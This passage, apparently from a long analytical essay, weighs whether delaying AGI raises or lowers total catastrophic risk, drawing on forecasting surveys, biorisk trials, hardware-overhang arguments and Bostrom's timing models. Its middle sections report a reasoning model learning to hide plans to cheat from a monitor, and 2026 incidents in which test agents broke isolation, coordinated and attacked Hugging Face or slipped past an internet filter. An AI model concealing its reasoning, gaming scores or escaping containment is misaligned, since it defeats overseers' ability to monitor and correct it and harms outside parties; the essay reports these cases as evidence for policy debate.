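Waiting ten years is therefore safer only if research in that time lowers the risk from AGI by more than about 0.7 percentage points, from 10% to below 9.3%. A smaller reduction would mean that the delay raises total risk, as Goertzel argued.

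If the risk from AGI starts at McAleese's 50%, it has to fall by only about 0.4 points for the delay to break even. The required fall is smaller when AGI is more dangerous, because a disaster during the delay would destroy a future that AGI might have destroyed anyway. McAleese expected the risk to fall by ten points in ten years, about twenty-five times the required amount.

But the 8% might not be spread evenly. If all the dangerous inventions arrived within the next ten years and humanity had to face them during the delay, the risk from AGI would have to fall by about 4.3 points from McAleese's 50% to compensate, which is still possible at his rate. From 10%, however, it would have to fall by 7.8 points, to little more than 2%. Someone who thinks AGI is fairly safe therefore needs to know when the other technologies will arrive, which is hard to predict, as the failed forecasts about nanotechnology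 show.

The table below applies the same calculation to the other estimates. It uses each group's figure for AI, spreads the other risks evenly, and shows how far the danger from AI would have to fall for a ten-year delay to break even. The tournament figures for AI assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Ord and the 2008 participants gave the chance of an AI disaster without assuming that anyone builds AGI, so their figures for the danger of building it would be higher.

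| Estimate | Risk from AI | Yearly background hazard | Fall needed, in percentage points | Fall needed, as a share of the AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, 2008 | 5% | 0.17% | 1.7 | a third |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 0.08% | 0.7 | 7% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 6% | 0.04% | 0.4 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 1% | 0.008% | 0.08 | 8% |

Ord and the superforecasters differ by a factor of ten on both AGI risk and other risks, yet their break-evens in the last column are almost the same. The break-even depends mostly on the ratio between the two risks, and people who give lower estimates of AGI risk also tend to give lower estimates of other risks. For the three later estimates, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it removes more than about a fourteenth of the AGI risk. The 2008 participants' estimates give a much higher break-even, partly because the participants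 were so worried about nanotechnology.

Even the 2008 hazard is only about a third of the 0.5% a year assumed in the previous section's example of critics who favour an immediate launch. But Goertzel's side could still be right at a lower hazard if safety research is slow enough. With Ord's figures, research that cut the risk from AGI by 0.5% of its current level each year would lower it from 10% to about 9.5% in ten years. That drop of 0.5 points is less than the required 0.7, so launching at once would be slightly safer. If Goertzel was right that researchers can learn little about AGI safety without early AGIs to study, a ban on building them could easily make progress that slow.

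Premise 5 requires the risk from other dangers in a world that is waiting for AGI, but the estimates for all these hazards are predictions of the future that forecasters actually expected. Many forecasters presumably expected AGI well before 2100. Their figures would be too low for a world that waits if they thought AGI would protect humanity from pathogens and war, and too high if they thought it would make those dangers worse.

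### Whether AI on the way to AGI makes other dangers worse

A 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, comes closer to separating these possibilities. A panel of experts estimated the chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, both in a world where AI progresses slowly until 2030 and in one where it comes to match or surpass the best humans. With rapid progress, the median expert gave 10% for a catastrophe related to AI and 15% for one from any cause. With slow progress, the median for an AI-related catastrophe was 2%, and the experts attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI.

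Those answers imply a risk of roughly 5% from everything except AI in each world. The calculation is rough, and a pandemic that someone started with an AI's help could count as either an AI risk or a non-AI risk. Still, if the experts had shared Goertzel's hope that advanced AI would protect people from other technologies, their answers would probably imply a clearly lower figure for the world with rapid progress. The survey covers disasters that would leave most people alive, so the panel may have judged the risk of extinction differently.

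Most of the research on how AI affects other dangers concerns biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic, whether accidental or deliberate, killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems.

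Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reached a similar result by a different method, combining historical cases with expert judgement. If AI substantially increased the number of science students able to make a dangerous virus, the yearly chance of a lone terrorist causing an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. These figures are highly uncertain.

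An AI that scores well on a test may still not be able to help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models. The models did not have the usual filters against dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without any human teaching on a series of tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus.

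Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and usually got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

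The trial is weak evidence that AI gives no help, because so few people succeeded with or without it. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the main tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so participants avoided several difficulties that a real attacker would face. But the participants were beginners, and AI might be more useful to someone who can recognise its mistakes. The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that newer systems could do.

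*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 people's predictions of the result. The median forecast was that 27% of participants with AI would succeed. Virologists were the least accurate, at 40%, and superforecasters the most accurate, at 16%. So specialists had underestimated how well AI would do on written tests and overestimated how well it would help beginners in a laboratory.

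After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. They did not expect such a result soon, and predicted a success rate of 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models.

COVID-19 killed millions of people without threatening humanity's survival, so an epidemic that kills 100,000 is far from an extinction event. Even so, applying the fivefold increase equally to the worst pandemics shows what it could mean for premise 5. Ord's one-in-thirty estimate for engineered pathogens would then contribute about 0.17% a year instead of 0.03%, and the total background hazard would rise from 0.08% to about 0.21%. A ten-year delay would have to cut a 10% risk from AGI by almost two percentage points to break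 even.

The higher hazard strengthens Goertzel's case for getting to a protective AGI if companies keep improving AI and stop just short of AGI, because humanity then has to live with that hazard while it waits. If they also stop improving the weaker systems, much of the extra hazard never appears. A pause could not remove the abilities of models that people can already download, but it could prevent the next models from being more dangerous.

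AI can also help with defence, though the examples so far are modest. In December 2019 the Canadian company BlueDot, which uses AI to search news reports for signs of disease, warned its clients about unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Doctors who monitor outbreaks by reading reports themselves noticed the cases at about the same time, and an early warning saves lives only if a government acts on it. In 2020 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used machine learning to find an antibiotic that cleared drug-resistant infections in mice, but antibiotics don't work against viruses.

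The experts in the 2025 study had more confidence in safeguards. They put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On their estimates, these two measures, neither of which needs AGI, would remove almost all of the risk that AI had added.

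### How far to trust the estimates

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in time to learn from it, so the best available test is whether people who accurately predict nearer events agree about distant ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's organisers checked forecasts on 38 questions whose answers had become known. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most accurate individuals did not share a particular view about extinction, so accuracy on short-term questions gives no reason to prefer either group's figures for 2100.

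The participants badly underestimated progress in AI. AI performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but in 2022 the superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was low partly because they doubted that advanced AI would arrive, and that doubt now looks excessive. Their 1% estimate for a world that does build AGI is less affected by this mistake, since they were asked to assume that AGI had arrived.

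The estimates also depend on who took part. A commenter on the tournament's results noted that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a leading concern. Another noted that about half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually worried about existential risk. The same may be true of the participants at the 2008 conference, who had chosen to spend four days on global catastrophes.

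The wording of a question can make an even larger difference. When the Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction as odds (such as "1 in 1,000") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of its employees thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, because they were more used to probabilities or had already formed an opinion, but the Institute had not tested this.

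A bias that scales every estimate by the same factor barely changes the break-even calculation. If AI and the other dangers are all ten times less likely than Ord thought, a ten-year delay still has to remove about a fourteenth of the risk from AGI to break even. A bias in the AI estimate alone would matter more. If Ord was right about the other dangers but AGI carries only a 1% risk, the delay would have to remove about four fifths of that risk.

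## Ways a delay could make AGI itself more dangerous

The break-even calculations assume that the danger from AGI falls or stays the same while humanity waits. If waiting made AGI more dangerous, an early launch would be safer even in a world without engineered pathogens or nanotechnology. Goertzel could then drop premises 3 and 4 (that other technologies are growing more dangerous and that AGI would protect people from them).

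Critics of delay have suggested that it could make AGI itself more dangerous. AGI might arrive more suddenly, researchers might have no early systems to learn from, or careful developers might leave the work to careless ones.

### Starting while computers are slow

The last of Goertzel and Pitt's nine proposals was to develop advanced AGI "sooner not later", which they admitted was a somewhat ironic way to keep progress at a measured pace. They reasoned that computers, programming languages and algorithms keep improving, so a team with a given idea for AGI would make slower progress in 2012 than in 2022. If serious work began early, people studying the ethics of AGI could keep up with the engineers, whereas if it began late, a builder with little interest in ethics could use powerful hardware to turn an idea into a finished system quickly.

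One worry about delay is a hardware overhang, in which computing power piles up unused and AI advances suddenly once someone exploits it. A small example came in 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network on two graphics cards made for video games and entered it in a leading image-recognition contest. It got about 15% of the images wrong, while the runner-up got 26% wrong. Neural networks and graphics cards had both existed for years, but few people had combined them on this scale.

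An early start avoids an overhang only if developers have an approach that works on slow computers. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which would have taken the fastest supercomputer of late 2010 roughly four years. A team that started then would probably have chosen a design that its machines could run, and might have learned little about the large neural networks that later succeeded. Goertzel and Pitt's argument is more convincing once a workable approach exists, because developers can then choose between developing it step by step and waiting while faster computers accumulate.

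### Hardware overhang after a pause

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, favoured a gradual transition to AGI so that people and institutions would have time to adapt. In a passage reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, the company added that many of its staff thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly. They expected an earlier AGI to leave less of a "compute overhang" and to make it easier for developers to coordinate.

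An overhang could speed up a takeoff in more than one way. Sotala and Yampolskiy described how a conceptual breakthrough might let AGIs run on far less hardware than before. The AGIs' owners could then copy them cheaply, and they might become numerous almost at once.

*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) applied the argument to a government ban on training more powerful models. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, wrote it in response to an open letter calling for a pause. She pointed out that most such proposals would not restrict hardware research, because the chips have many other uses. The computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. If governments then lifted the ban all at once, developers could use the whole gain immediately.

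Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold each year. At fourfold growth, a 16-fold jump equals only two years of progress. If safety researchers used the ten years well, the delay could still be worthwhile despite a sudden two-year advance at the end.

The jump would be much larger if people kept improving algorithms during the pause. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) includes this possibility in its warning about overhangs. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, over ten years they would multiply the effect of the hardware by about 1,000, for a combined gain of about 16,000-fold. Without a pause, hardware and algorithms together would improve about eightfold a year, so the jump would bring almost five years of ordinary progress at once.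 A pause that also covered research on algorithms would avoid most of the jump, but inspectors would find this research much harder to detect than a large data centre.

Belrose noted that lifting a ban gradually would reduce the danger, but she doubted that politicians would manage it. Her calculation assumes that chips would keep improving as fast as before. A long ban might slow that improvement, since AI companies are now among the biggest buyers of advanced chips.

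Several LessWrong readers doubted that overhang explained OpenAI's choices. One asked why someone who feared an overhang would raise money to manufacture more AI chips, as Altman, the company's chief executive, was later doing. Another thought that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between developers, which would make coordination harder. A third questioned the basic claim, arguing that if AGI came very soon, companies could still buy much more computing power, so the overhang might be large then too.

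Hurrying to avoid an overhang also leaves researchers less time to work on safety before the takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* acknowledges this but argues that time during the takeoff is more useful. The argument depends on how much more useful it is. Suppose that a ten-year pause would shorten the takeoff from three years to one. Researchers would gain ten years before the takeoff and lose two during it, so the pause would be a net loss only if a year during the takeoff were more than five times as useful as a year before it. That is possible, because researchers could then study the dangerous systems directly, but nobody has measured the ratio.

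### What early systems can teach

In a 2010 essay, Goertzel proposed building artificial toddlers, video game characters, robot butlers and helpers for scientists, so that researchers could study the ethics and intelligence of real systems from the start. Goertzel and Pitt planned to begin teaching the AI in game worlds, where human players would reward or reproach it for how it treated others. They wanted the lessons to suit its stage of development, because an AI that had not yet learned to share with its peers would get little from instruction about the abstract nature of justice.

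Belrose thought the history of AI safety supported this approach. Before GPT-3, she wrote, researchers had nothing remotely like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they relied on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. She thought most of that work had been of little use, and noted that MIRI itself had said its research had failed. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions and let plausible but false ideas survive because nobody could test them.

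Reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably the best example of learning from real systems. People compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. This means nobody has to define helpfulness in a formula. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. Goertzel had expected something similar when he wrote that an AGI would learn human values best through interaction.

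Such training can also hide a fault. In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied a model that wrote out its reasoning before answering and found that it sometimes explicitly planned to cheat on programming tasks. A second model caught much of the cheating by reading this reasoning. When the researchers penalised the first model for writing down plans to cheat, it often learned to cheat without writing them down.

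This result weakens one of Belrose's reasons for optimism. She argued that training would almost certainly remove an AI's secret plan to kill people, because such a plan would not help it earn good ratings. But training changes a model according to its score, so it puts no direct pressure on a plan that doesn't affect the score. A reader of her essay added that planning and acquiring knowledge do raise scores on many tests, and that an AI good at both might come to value power. However, researchers found the concealment only because they had a real model to examine, which supports her case for experiments.

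A much more serious failure came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

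People could learn from this attack without suffering a catastrophe, as Goertzel would have expected from systems well short of superintelligence. But his plan also relied on people noticing what early systems were doing. The attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the developer of a more capable system took a week to discover such an attack, it might be too late to correct anything.

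The incident supports both sides of the argument about learning. Belrose feared in 2023 that researchers would be able to study only GPT-4. If that had happened, they would probably not have seen hundreds of agents cooperate in this way. But the incident also shows that companies had already built systems they did not understand well enough to contain, so a pause on building stronger models would leave researchers plenty to study in the existing ones.

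In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt judged that practical work on AGI was in no danger of getting ahead of the theory of its ethics. They wanted progress slow enough for people to revise their designs at every stage using what they had learned from the previous one. By that standard, their argument, which favoured starting work in 2012, would favour slowing down in 2026.

Bostrom favors placing the delay late because he expects safety research to advance fastest once developers have a system capable of AGI but have not yet released it widely. At that stage, they can examine the actual system and use its abilities in their research. How far AI can take over such research remains uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were already doing much of the troubleshooting that its researchers used to need help with. But more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully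 had needed at least one human intervention.

### Who builds AGI if careful developers stop

Goertzel and Pitt worried about what would happen if governments tried to ban AGI after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, when some achievement convinces the public that useful human-level AGI is close. They argued that some countries would see too much to gain from AGI to give it up, and would keep working on it while the others negotiated. They thought a ban might succeed only if severe technical problems then slowed progress and gave diplomats time to catch up.

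They expected a ban before that moment to fail because governments could not say what to prohibit. Any rule broad enough to stop AGI might also cover search engines, trading software and military planning systems. They found it absurd that a government might limit the intelligence of video game characters, and expected hackers to release smarter ones anyway.

Some have argued that a failed ban on AGI could be far riskier than no ban at all, because research would move from countries that obeyed it to "rogue nations" that did not. This might slow AGI down somewhat, but it would also make the first AGI less likely to come from people who cared about its ethics.

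Belrose predicted something similar if only some Western countries paused. She expected the least cautious researchers to join laboratories in countries without a ban, perhaps working remotely. Others would run illegal projects on rented computers abroad. Law-abiding companies would exploit loopholes, for instance by building models just small enough to escape the rules. Safety researchers might need official permission for experiments, which would slow their work. As the countries outside the pause caught up, political pressure to end it would grow, and governments would find it hard to lift the ban gradually.

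She also opposed a pause that every country joined, because she thought the powers needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. This objection would remain even if inspectors could detect every violation, though its strength depends on how much power they would need.

Belrose argued that governments do not pause most new technologies, so those who want a pause must show that it would help. A reader on LessWrong replied that this put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe. The reader agreed, however, that a pause would depend on whether other countries joined.

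Bostrom's list of ways that a pause could go wrong includes many of the same dangers, and some that arise even when a pause works for a while:

- It might come too early, so that people see no benefit and refuse to pause later, when it would help more.
- An exemption for national security might move AI research into military programmes, which are more secretive and more interested in destructive uses.
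- Warnings might go unheeded without any disaster following, and people would then distrust those who had given them.
- A temporary pause might become permanent, and humanity would lose the benefits of superintelligence altogether.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so he shows that a pause could backfire but not that it probably would. Some of the outcomes would also result from quite different policies. A national ban that is easy to evade is unlikely to prevent AGI forever, and rogue states are unlikely to end up with AGI under a worldwide ban with thorough inspections.

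He therefore judges pauses by how people would carry them out. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to spend part of its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new regulators and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart. A government moratorium could last longer, but it would carry a greater risk of militarisation and of outlasting its purpose. An international prohibition could close the gap between countries, but the risk of it becoming permanent would be greater still.

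### The case that people can slow down

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace argued that people worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing its development. She pointed out that societies have slowed or stopped many technologies with obvious value. Scientists have largely refrained from cloning humans, and experiments in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, have met strong resistance. American regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines for decades, although the bacterium kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

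Her examples show that people do sometimes hold back useful technologies, but Goertzel and Pitt had made a narrower claim. They could not find an advanced economy that had slowed a vaguely defined technology, already profitable in many industries, because of speculative dangers in the distant future. Human cloning is easy to define and has never been important to industry. AI is a harder case, although its dangers seem less speculative after the events of 2026.

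Grace also questioned whether the race to AGI resembles an ordinary arms race, in which the winner gains an advantage over its rivals. If an unsafe AGI would probably kill its builders along with everyone else, a country that believed this would have no reason to build one, even if its rivals carried on. Persuading governments of the danger could therefore reduce the need for enforcement. But a government that still expected AGI to be safe, or thought only its own engineers could make it safe, would want to build it first.

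She thought slowing down could begin without a treaty. Researchers can decline to work on dangerous projects, and companies can keep some discoveries to themselves. These measures might gain some time without giving anyone the powers that Belrose feared.

More recent proposals for international limits try to meet the objection about enforcement by controlling computing power. In 2025, governance researchers at MIRI, which had once hoped to prove AGI safe, drafted an agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the computation used to train an AI. Inspectors would track advanced chips and check how they were used. Existing AI services could continue.

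A limit on computation partly answers Goertzel and Pitt's objection that nobody can define what to ban. An inspector would only have to check whether a data centre is doing more calculations than the agreement allows, not judge whether a video game character is too intelligent. The largest data centres are also hard to hide, because they consume as much electricity as a city. But the limit would have to fall as algorithms improved, since developers could achieve the same result with less computation. MIRI's draft would therefore also prohibit some research, which is much harder to monitor than the number of chips. If superintelligence could eventually run on consumer hardware, as Bostrom warns, even the chips might be impossible to track.

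He also suggests a more modest arrangement, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period if their projects were about equally advanced when dangerous systems became possible. Inspectors would confirm that the biggest AI centres were idle. This would be less intrusive than a permanent ban and leave less time for cheating. The two countries remain far from such an agreement. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, but not to limit what either side may build.

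### Goertzel's halt that would not happen

The argument about careless builders is hard to combine with premise 2, that demanding proof would delay AGI. Goertzel did not expect humanity to halt progress, but he feared that the Scary Idea would do harm if more people believed it. If progress continued anyway, the main harm would be that a less careful builder finished first.

Suppose that an AGI from a careful company has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, and one from its careless rival has a 30% risk. If the careful company has a 60% chance of finishing first, the overall risk is

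0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%.

If the careful company stops and the rival carries on at the same speed, the risk rises to 30% because the less careful company builds AGI first. AGI arrives no later, so none of the increase comes from the background hazard that the five-premise argument relies on.

But the careful company may make the race more dangerous. If competition leads both companies to cut corners, and this raises the risk from each by more than 12 percentage points, the world would be safer with the careful company out of the race. A company that thinks of itself as careful has an incentive to underestimate this effect.

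Opponents of delay therefore cannot apply both arguments in full to the same policy. A rule that binds everyone postpones AGI, so humanity faces other dangers without it for longer, whereas a rule that binds only the cautious changes who builds AGI more than when it is built. A ban that some countries ignore would do a little of each, as Goertzel and Pitt recognised. Premise 2 is therefore true of an effective international agreement but doubtful for restraint by a few researchers, which was all the Singularity Institute could hope to bring about in 2010.

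### When companies paused in 2026

In its 2023 statement, OpenAI said that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. The blogger Scott Alexander was sceptical, and in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* he compared the statement to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also dropped a pledge in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under its new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One would expect this if companies believe that stopping alone mostly helps their rivals.

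Yet both companies paused some work that summer. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of its latest models' training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After discovering that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

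OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it was pausing other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

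Competitors continued to launch models, with Anthropic releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announcing Gemini 4 Argon eight days later. But both models must have been well advanced before OpenAI's second pause, so these announcements are not evidence that the pause moved work elsewhere or made a rival hurry. Not every competitor tried to take advantage of the pause, since Meta said in September that it had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

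These pauses lasted weeks, and some covered only part of a company's work, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a halt of several years. They are some evidence against the idea that competition makes any unilateral restraint impossible. They also fit Goertzel's plan better than the Institute's, because neither company was waiting for a proof of safety. Both had built powerful systems, found that they could not control them reliably, and stopped some of the work to improve their safeguards.

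## Counting the people who die during a delay

In an essay reprinted by IEET, a technology think tank, Goertzel compared holding back AGI to killing his grandmother. He expected AGI to cure diseases and extend life. If it would, some people it could have saved will die during a delay, even if the delay does not raise the chance of a catastrophe. This reason for haste does not depend on pathogens or nanotechnology, but readers can easily merge it with his hope that AGI would keep nasty people from misusing other technologies, which he expresses a few lines earlier.

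About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is just under 0.8% of the world's population. Humanity survives these losses, whereas premise 5 concerns disasters from which it would not recover. Ord's estimates imply a background risk of such a disaster of about 0.08% a year. If the disaster killed everyone, that risk would amount to about 6.5 million deaths on average for each year of waiting. This is about a tenth of the ordinary death toll, but the disaster would also prevent future generations from being born.

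Even for someone who cares only about the number of deaths, whether to delay depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe, as well as on how many people would die in the meantime. Suppose that a safe AGI would end all ordinary deaths at once, that launching it today carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and that another year of research would cut this risk to 9%. Of 8.2 billion people, a launch today would save 7.38 billion on average. A launch next year would save about 7.41 billion, even though 62 million people would have died during the delay. If the research cut the risk by only half a percentage point, launching today would save more.

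### Future generations

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked how much a delay loses if future people count as much as living ones. He assumed that an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and that each of its roughly ten trillion stars could support ten billion people. On those figures, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

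Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming case for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, later writers have mostly used the phrase for the loss if humanity never expands, rather than the loss from expanding late.

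If Bostrom was right, people who count future generations fully can almost ignore deaths during a delay. Premise 5 still matters to them, though, because if waiting raises the total risk of existential catastrophe, as Goertzel believed, the same reasoning implies that they should hurry.

Bostrom also considered a person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad because it harms people who live, not because it prevents others from being born. He argued that someone who holds this view might still want speed if people now alive have a reasonable chance of living long enough to benefit from advanced technology. They would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and Bostrom did not try to say where the balance lay.

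### The surgery analogy and the 97% test

Bostrom attempted that calculation 23 years later in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which counts only people who already exist. He was replying partly to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom wrote that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

Bostrom compared building superintelligence to heart surgery, where other writers had compared it to Russian roulette. A patient with badly blocked arteries might die on the operating table, but without the operation he will die within months. If the operation succeeds, he gains many years in better health. He could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but he might have a heart attack before one is available.

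The paper's simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom assumed, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. A person who faced that rate for ever would live about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

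(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

Almost all of that tolerance comes from the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%, or to 67% if those lives were also twice as good. Bostrom called the 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, but he did not estimate the chance that ageing could be cured to that extent.

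### How long to wait

People can delay AGI without giving it up, so Bostrom also modeled safety research that lowers the risk each year. His timing model has the same structure as Binder's, but it replaces the background hazard with an individual's chance of dying from any cause while waiting, which he set at 2.5% a year.

Call this personal death rate *m*₀ and the rate after a successful launch *m*₁. As before, *p* is the risk from launching and *k* the rate at which research reduces it. Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as

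*k* × *p* + *m*₁ > *m*₀ × (1 − *p*).

The left side is the reduction in AGI risk, plus a small allowance for the life people enjoy while they wait. The right side is the chance of dying before a launch that would have gone well. The time to launch is when the two sides are equal, at *p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*).

The table gives some of Bostrom's results. The paper prints 14.3 years for the wait shown here as 31.4. A reader who recreated the model corrected the figure, and the formula does give 31.4.

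| Yearly fall in the risk | 20% risk at the start | 50% risk at the start | 95% risk at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once |
| 0.1% | launch at once | launch at once | wait 16.9 years |
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | wait 31.4 years |
| 10% | wait 8 months | wait 9.4 years | wait 15.5 years |
| 50% | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.8 years |
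| 90% | wait 1.3 years | wait 1.7 years | wait 2.0 years |

In the last column, the longest waits are in the middle, where research is quick enough to be worth waiting for but slow enough to take decades. If research achieves almost nothing, people who wait grow old and die without making the launch much safer. If research is very fast, the risk soon falls so low that further waiting gains little.

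These answers depend heavily on the assumed death rate. At 2.5% a year, about 200 million people would die annually, more than three times the actual 62 million. Bostrom's model gives everyone the same chance of dying next year, but most real deaths are among the old, and most people now alive are fairly young. In the case with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, using the actual death rate (and letting it rise slowly as today's population ages) lengthens the best wait from eight months to about ten years. Counting only existing people therefore does not by itself favour a launch within months.

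### Discounting, caution and the worse off

Many people care less about benefits in the distant future than about benefits now. Bostrom tried a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes 1,400 expected years worth about as much as 33 undiscounted ones, and 40 expected years worth about as much as 18. The highest risk worth taking, if the alternative is never to launch, then drops from 97% to about 44%. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the advice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

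Discounting can also favor an earlier launch. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, an impatient person wants it to start sooner. When Bostrom assumed that life after the launch would be twice as good, raising the discount rate shortened many of the waits.

He also allowed for caution. Few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, which suggests that they value the next ten years of life more than ten years in the distant future. Adding this to a model that already includes discounting and a doubled quality of life lengthens the waits somewhat. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and the launch would still carry a risk of about 21% that everyone dies.

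An average also hides conflicts of interest. A healthy 25-year-old can wait 20 years for a safer launch, but an 85-year-old would probably die first. Someone who is poor or in constant pain has less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. Many moral philosophers give extra weight to helping people who are badly off, a position called prioritarianism. Bostrom argued that this position favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor generally have most to gain from one.

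Bostrom considered an exception, which is that some people think about 70 years make a full life and further years add little. On that view the young have the stronger claim, because a failed launch would deprive them of a full life, and the best launch date is much later. Bostrom replied that old age seems dispensable mainly because it often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cited a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

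### Reaching AGI quickly and then pausing

The models so far assume people could launch AGI today. Bostrom then separated the time needed to build it from any pause between building and releasing it. This let him quantify his view that safety research goes fastest at the start of such a pause. He assumed it would slow once researchers had dealt with the easier problems.

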